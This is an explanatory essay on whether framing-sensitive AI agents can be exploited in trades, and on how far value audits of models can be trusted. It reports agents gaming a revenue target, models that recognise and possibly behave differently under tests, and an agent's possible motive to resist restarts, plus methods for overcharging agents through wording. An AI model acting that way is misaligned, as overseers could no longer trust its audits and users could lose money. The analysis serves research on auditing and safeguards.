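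Song and colleagues partly tested this in 2025 by putting 60,000 separate choices between gambles to ten Llama models. Five were base models, which had only learned to predict text and so come closest to Goldstein's description. A mixture of consistent rankings usually described their choices best, as Goldstein assumes, but no test found substantial evidence that a base model violated transitivity. Of 600 tests across all ten models, 11 found such evidence, all in versions trained for chat or instructions. Only one of the 11 concerned majority cycles, the kind of violation a simple money pump needs. Framing also mattered, since six of the 11 came from questions that gave the chances as percentages and the prizes with dollar signs.

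### Models trained to reason and act

Later training bears directly on the third step, though Goldstein treats it as irrelevant because the model still produces probabilities over words. While a model learns from text, it does best if its probabilities match how often writers give each answer. If developers then reward it for finishing tasks, it does best by picking the most successful action every time, so its probability can concentrate on one answer.

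A reasoning model can also work out the expected value of each option in writing before it answers. If its calculation is correct, the most likely continuation may be to choose the option with the highest expected value, even though Goldstein is right that choosing the most likely continuation differs from choosing the most valuable action.

There is some evidence that reasoning makes models' choices less dependent on framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles with known payoffs. Reasoning models hardly changed their choices when the order changed or when gains became losses, and they behaved much like an agent that maximises its expected payoff. Conversational models were sensitive to both changes. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the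 difference.

The benefit may not extend to ordinary advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They worded the same odds in different ways, such as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that was consistent in the gambling test, changed its advice in 32.6% of cases, perhaps because these decisions have no payoff to calculate.

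The answer flipped directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. That is reassuring for someone who reads the advice, but less so if an agent buys when the answer is "yes" and otherwise does nothing. In about a tenth of cases, the answer went from "yes" when the question mentioned success to "uncertain" when it mentioned failure. A seller who writes the description could therefore secure some sales by mentioning success instead of failure.

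Traders can also exploit framing in a way that doesn't depend on Goldstein's argument, because a model whose probabilities change with the wording already breaks the second step. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a simple case. Half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.60 when asked in one style and 0.40 when asked in the other. A trader who buys a bet on the claim at 0.40 and sells it at 0.60 earns 0.20, whether or not the claim is true.

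Dragonevskiy attributes models' inconsistency across framings to the training objective rather than the architecture. In experiments on small open models, a bettor could exploit differences in a model's answers across question formats, and between a question and its negation, for a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against such bets cut the profits from negated questions by two orders of magnitude. Half the runs initially collapsed into uninformative answers, but adding a term to the objective that rewarded accurate probabilities fixed this. The experiments covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work on larger ones, but they count against the idea that training can't fix the problem.

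Some recent agents also judge a deal as a whole. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, GPT-6 Astra proposed that two roasters swap equal lots of coffee at about 33 times the normal price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused, saying the swap had no economic substance. Pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents did make such trades, but the trades helped each agent meet a revenue target. An apparent money pump may therefore be two agents gaming a badly chosen target.

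### A loss without circular preferences

An agent can lose money even if its ranking never changes. Buchanan and Foster found few cycles when twelve models chose between investment portfolios, with 85.7% to 100% of tested triples free of them. Every model also passed the test of preferring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed how strongly a model preferred one to the other. In a trade, strength of preference determines how much an agent will pay.

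Suppose a shopping agent values X at 100 and Y at 80 when asked about each separately. It owns Y. When a seller asks what it would pay to exchange Y for X, it agrees to pay 35. By those valuations, the exchange is worth only 100 − 80 = 20, so the agent loses 15.

To repeat the trick, the seller has to get the agent back to Y. It can return to the original wording and offer 20 for the reverse exchange, which the agent considers fair. If the agent starts with 100 in cash, the trades go as follows:

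| Trade | Agent holds | Cash | Total at its own valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Y | 100 | 180 |
| Pays 35 to exchange Y for X | X | 65 | 165 |
| Receives 20 to exchange X for Y | Y | 85 | 165 |
| Pays 35 to exchange Y for X | X | 50 | 150 |

Each further round costs the agent 15. After five payments it has lost 75 and cannot afford a sixth. A test for circular preferences would not detect the flaw, because the agent prefers X to Y under both wordings.

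The seller may not need to repeat the trick on the same agent. If 1,000 customers use the same model and each makes the exchange once, they lose a total of 15,000, and no single customer's trading record contains a loop.

### Purchases and bargains on a user's behalf

Real models give inconsistent valuations of this kind. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems that ask a language model how much a person would pay for something. They gave six models descriptions of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Sometimes they asked for the highest price the user would pay for one item, and sometimes they showed two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If the answers reflect a single set of values, the two methods should agree about the difference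 between the offers.

The team asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, then looked for the dollar values that best fitted its average answers. No model's answers fitted a single set of values in every group of questions. Averaged over three user descriptions, the typical error left after fitting was $8 to $18 for flights, $38 to $142 for apartments and $104 to $247 for hotels. This was at most about 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, so the larger errors may not mean that models are worse at valuing hotels in general.

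The two methods clearly disagreed in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5%, they favoured different offers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, six out of 48, and GPT-5.5 was among the models with only one. Ford and colleagues didn't have anyone try to profit from the gaps, and they didn't test people, who also give inconsistent valuations. Still, the seller in the example needs only a disagreement about the amount, even without a reversal.

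The language of an offer can matter even more. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, had six older models act as assistants that decide whether a user should accept money in return for some inconvenience. The table shows how much a model required for a one-hour wait, meaning the amount at which it accepted half the time:

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
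|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues describe the largest changes as two orders of magnitude, but the payment Llama required rose more than a thousandfold from English to Chinese. Figures above €1,000 may be refusals to trade at all rather than actual prices. The smaller differences are easier to exploit. A business that wanted customers to wait could pay users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about €6 each if it made the offer in Chinese, while the same model would require €30 in Dutch. Differences in the cost of living don't explain the pattern well.

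Minor changes to the prompt also affected how much money the models required. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's requirement fell from €5.32 to €2.49. Asking the models to reason first lowered the amount for all six, in Mixtral's case from €7.95 to €0.55. Most models had turned down free money in at least one scenario where the offer involved no inconvenience, and reasoning made them less likely to refuse it. Cedro and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this sensitivity to wording.

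A seller might also influence a model by mentioning what other people choose. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices don't show which currency people like, since anyone would take the larger amount. Both models still came to favour Tenits, and they favoured Tanas when the researchers swapped the names.

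In a version where people actually preferred one currency, 37.5% of the runs followed the crowd when doing so cost nothing, but only 17.0% did when it meant giving up half the expected payout. Following the crowd can be sensible, because a popular currency may be easier to spend, but it is hard to justify at that price. The decline suggests an exploiter would do better with small overcharges than large ones. These models are old, and newer ones may not be misled by the example.

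### What an exploiter needs, and how to take it away

An exploiter can take money from an agent repeatedly only if the exploiter controls the wording and makes many offers, and the agent doesn't remember its past trades. The exploiter also has to know how each wording affects the agent's choices, which it can learn by testing the model itself. Whatever it learns then applies to every customer who uses that model.

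| What the exploiter needs | Safeguard | What the safeguard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the wording | Software puts every offer into one standard form before the model reads it | Claims that are hard to standardise, such as what other customers prefer |
| A valuation that changes between questions | The user or the software sets a price for each item once, and the agent may not exceed it | A price that was wrong from the start |
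| No memory of past trades | Software keeps a record and blocks any trade that returns the agent to an earlier item with less money | A single bad purchase |
| Repeated offers | A limit on total spending and on the number of exchanges | Small losses spread over many customers |

Standardizing the wording has the most direct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote all probabilities in the same form in an experiment on three models, the share of changed recommendations dropped from 34.2% to 6.7%. Consistency training is meant to achieve the same result by changing the model itself, but it can also make a wrong valuation permanent.

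In the example of X and Y, a fixed price would prevent the first loss, because the agent could never pay more than 20 for the exchange. A record of trades would act one step later. Because the agent started with Y and 100 in cash, the record would block a return to Y with only 85, limiting the loss to 15.

The record should probably be kept in ordinary software, not only in the model's context. Goldstein points out that a model could make its later answers fit its earlier ones if it can see them. But in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, models became less consistent when they could see their recent choices. Letting a model consider related decisions together may help more. In a follow-up by Yechiam and Tarabeih, when GPT-4o answered a set of similar lottery questions all at once, other people's reported choices influenced it only where following them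 cost nothing.

### Could exploitability help people keep control?

Goldstein sees a possible benefit in this weakness. If advanced language models came to hold much of the economy's resources and turned against people, people could offer them losing trades until they had little left. Goldstein argues that even a model that knew about the weakness would keep accepting, because its actions would still come from its word probabilities. Memory within a conversation might let a model avoid the losing trades, so Goldstein suggests that short conversations could be safer.

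The plan has serious problems. An AI system that wanted to protect its resources could use the safeguards of a careful shopper, such as a spending limit or a separate program that checks its trades. It could also refuse to trade with people. The plan would work only if the weakness survived in systems capable enough to be dangerous, after their makers had tried for years to remove it to protect paying customers.

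Short conversations also have a drawback, since an agent that works on a task for days needs to remember what it has done. They might even give an agent a reason to try to prevent a restart. As Goldstein notes, an agent whose preferences form during a conversation can't expect the next conversation to produce an agent that shares them.

If people can exploit an agent whose choices depend on framing, so can criminals and other AI systems. They could use the same kind of trade to take money from agents that shop, book and bargain for ordinary users, long before anyone needed to use it to drain a hostile system's resources.

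## Can an audit establish what a model values?

A seller can test a shopping agent to find wording that makes it overpay, and a buyer can test it before trusting it with money. A value audit is meant to establish what a model values, but it covers a limited number of questions, so its conclusion is always partly a prediction about untested settings. The finding that a model puts privacy above creativity is useful only if the model also protects privacy when, for example, a customer asks for a lively biography of a neighbour.

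Khan and colleagues name three assumptions behind audits of cultural values. The first is that the results reflect the model and not the design of the test. The second is that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. The third is that a prompt can reliably make the model take a given culture's view. They conclude that none of the three holds in general, although each might hold in narrower circumstances.

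### What happens to the neutral answers?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked which of two values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which, for example, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial has to choose between two actions. A language model had listed the values behind each action, so every choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others. (Wang and colleagues would not call these revealed preferences.)

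The team used a rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 reversed ones. With forced choices in both parts, Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "it depends" in the stated part, it scored about 0.7, and the correlation rose markedly across the other models too. But when models could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

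All three tests used the same models, but the answers that went into the rankings changed because the team dropped the neutral ones. In the stated-preference part, this removes comparisons on which a model has no firm view, where forcing it to pick a letter would mostly add noise. In the dilemmas, it can remove nearly every answer, since some Mistral models with 8 billion parameters were neutral on almost all of them. The team excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model at exactly 99% would still be ranked on 16 values from only 30 decisive answers.

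Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking. Suppose privacy wins two comparisons and ties in 28, while truthfulness wins 25 and loses five. Without the ties, privacy has a win rate of 100% and ranks above truthfulness, which has 83%.

The correlation of 0.7 is encouraging, but it covers only the preferences that a model was willing to state. When asked to state their preferences, models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. An audit that reported the correlation without this share would make the models look far more predictable than they are. A developer also cannot ensure that a model follows its stated ranking by putting that ranking in the system prompt. When Mahajan and colleagues told each model to follow its own ranking strictly, a few models moved closer to it, but many moved further away, including the Claude models.

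Khan and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they revisited Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. They conclude that such a hierarchy may come from the test rather than from a deep bias in the model.

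That is a good reason to distrust the hierarchy, but it is only weak evidence that GPT-4o would treat everyone equally. Developers probably train models to say that all lives have equal value, and a model could learn to say so without learning to act on it. The better format is probably the one that is closer to how the model will be used. For example, an agent that has to send the only free ambulance to one of two addresses can't answer "no preference".

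### Do the results survive a change of format?

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. Reversing the options could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

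In a second experiment, models judged cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings significantly changed the result on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect of assigning roles is weaker evidence of a fault, since people in those roles might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

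Sometimes an audit mismeasures a model's preferences because of how its questions are designed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier audit that used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed Llama 2's preferences. The earlier audit had also spread the victims unevenly between the two labels. If elderly people die in Case 1 more often than in Case 2, a model that always answers "Case 1" seems willing to sacrifice the elderly. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, some models chose more or less at random on several dimensions. Llama 2 is a very old model, but unbalanced questions would mislead an auditor just as easily today.

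*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) fairly objects that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts in studies of this kind comes from the scoring. When a language model judged whether the answers were correct, scores varied much less between paraphrased prompts, even for older models. Auditors should check their scoring before they blame the model. But the judge could compare these replies with right answers, which don't exist for questions such as whether privacy matters more than creativity.

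The length of a model's answers also matters. Most audits collect short answers, while people often use models to write long ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred values from both kinds of answer, using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from five families. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. For the long answers, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, most important first, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

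The short and long answers gave only weakly correlated values. Rankings based on five arguments also differed considerably from those based on 10 or 20. Post-training generally improved agreement between short and long answers, but only modestly.

Part of the mismatch could be measurement error. Suppose that only half of the variation in each set of scores is real, and the rest is noise. Even if the underlying values were identical, the two sets would then have an expected correlation of only

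$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

OLMo 7B gave inconsistent rankings even when Nair and Wang repeated the same long task, which may partly explain its poor result. The order of arguments in an essay may also reflect writing habits as much as values. Still, an auditor with only short answers from a small model has little basis for predicting which values its essays will favour.

### How many framings does an audit need?

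Repeating a question many times makes the average answer to that question precise. It does nothing about the chance that a different wording would have given a different average. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between framings and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same framing. If auditors draw $F$ framings at random and collect $n$ answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

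$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Fn}$$

All $n$ answers to a framing share that framing's effect, so only adding more framings can average it out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise splits the error of ordinary tests into a part from the choice of questions and a part from chance in the answers.

Suppose auditors score each answer from −1 (strongly against privacy) to 1 (strongly for it), with $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.5$. They can afford 1,000 answers:

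| Framings | Answers to each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

An auditor who used one framing and treated the answers as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence would calculate an error of $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$. The true error is almost 13 times as large. Such mistakes occur in practice. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

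The formula assumes that the framings are a fair sample of the ones that matter. Twenty near-copies of a sentence would make $\sigma_b$ look small, while rewordings that change the meaning would inflate it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends first deciding what the test measures, then varying only features irrelevant to that and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

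Kishore illustrates the limits of repeating the same prompt with simulated data, in which language models rate how appropriate students' written requests are. Repeated ratings from the same model and prompt agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, whereas four ratings from two prompts and two models gave 0.88. A value audit can't vary the model being audited, but it can use several models to judge the answers.

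The effect of wording also depends on what auditors measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of answers, but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas they contained. Auditors therefore need a small pilot study to estimate $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_w$ before they decide how many framings to write.

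Miller shows that lowering the temperature to 0, as in *Mind the Gap* and the ladder test, can increase the variation between questions. If a model's chance of answering "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, those chances have a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1, so the variance triples to 1/4.

A precise average still doesn't make the model predictable in any one setting. With 20 framings and 50 answers to each, the error in predicting the model's average answer to a new framing is

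$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.21$$

Asking more questions cannot bring this figure below 0.2, because the next customer will use one particular framing, not the average of all of them. The spread between framings therefore matters to that customer at least as much as the average.

### When the rules are unclear

Auditors also need a standard to judge the answers by. One candidate is the model specification, a company's document setting out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in these specifications by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to face their company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

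Twelve models answered, and another model scored how strongly each reply favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. The models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

Three judge models checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the published specification that OpenAI trains all five to follow. The judges found a problem with all five replies in 0.7% of cases where the five models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. If five very different replies all seem to break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable reply. For example, a request might have a legitimate research use but also carry some risk. Helping could break a safety rule, and refusing could break the instruction to assume good intentions.

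Rules can also be too loose. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative, but the judges passed every reply.

The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of 5,000 replies and o3 in 36%. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. The o3 judge rated this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission as a failure of accuracy. An audit's pass rate could therefore be quite different depending on which judge it used.

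The requests were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts. They still give auditors a reason to check whether the rules settle a case before calling a model inconsistent. A model's answers may vary because its developers' rules don't settle the case.

### What a sound audit would report

With problems like these, readers need enough detail to see how far a result could have depended on the auditors' choices. A sound audit would report:

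- the situations the result covers, and how the auditors chose the framings before they saw any answers
- the answer options, the share of neutral, refused and unreadable answers, and the results with and without them
- the spread between framings as well as the average
- the model's version, the date, the temperature and the reasoning setting
- how often the judges agreed with each other and with people
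- how well the answers predicted behaviour that the auditors observed separately

Khan and colleagues would add an adversarial check, in which someone tries to overturn the conclusion by making small changes to the test.

To calibrate audits that look for change in a model, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows the routine that laboratories use for scales. The auditor first compares two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. The auditor then changes the model by known amounts and checks that the test detects each change. If a later audit finds no change, the auditor should report how large a change the test could have missed.

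Kaplan trained two small models on varying shares of subtly harmful medical advice. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, normally reasons before it answers. When it did, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose. An operator who turned off reasoning to save money could therefore get a noticeably worse model than the one that passed the audit. A single score across all the traits would also have hidden the change, because it affected only some of them.

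Even a clean result leaves room for rare behaviour. Suppose that none of 3,000 independent tests shows a certain fault. A model with the fault in one conversation out of 1,000 would pass all of them with a probability of

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 5\%$$

so the auditors can't confidently rule out that rate. The audit also can't show that a stated preference works as a motive, or that the model's values will stay the same through a long task.

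### What if the model recognises the test?

Better sampling can't correct for a model that behaves differently when tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

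The models had been told to look for tests, so the result shows what they can recognise, and they may notice less in ordinary use. The measurement also depends on framing, since questions that bring out this ability in one model work less well on others. Auditors can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to see whether it has noticed a test, either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often recognises tests and doesn't always mention it.

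A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that conflicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies. In one, researchers altered models' internal sense of being tested, and this changed their safety-related behaviour, though not always in the same direction. In the other, adding or removing remarks about a test in the models' written reasoning had little or no effect on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that claims about safety can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

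If a model does behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, an audit's error can be large. Suppose a model protects privacy in 99% of the conversations it thinks are tests and 90% of those it thinks are real. It recognises 80% of the audit's questions as tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests. The audit will find that the model protects privacy 97% of the time, but in real conversations the rate will be 91%, which means about three times as many failures. Testing more framings would make the 97% estimate more precise but would not correct the error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

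One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's last reply and having the new model write its own. The replies are used to forecast how the new model will behave, and after release the company can compare the forecast with the model's behaviour, which few value audits attempt. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports a study of GPT-5.4. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. The new model also suspected a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use.

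This is probably the best available evidence that a test can predict conduct, but it covers only the kinds of conversation people were already having. The method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools, because the auditor has to reproduce the files, websites and accounts the agent would find. An agent with access to a customer's accounts can also do far more damage than one that only talks.
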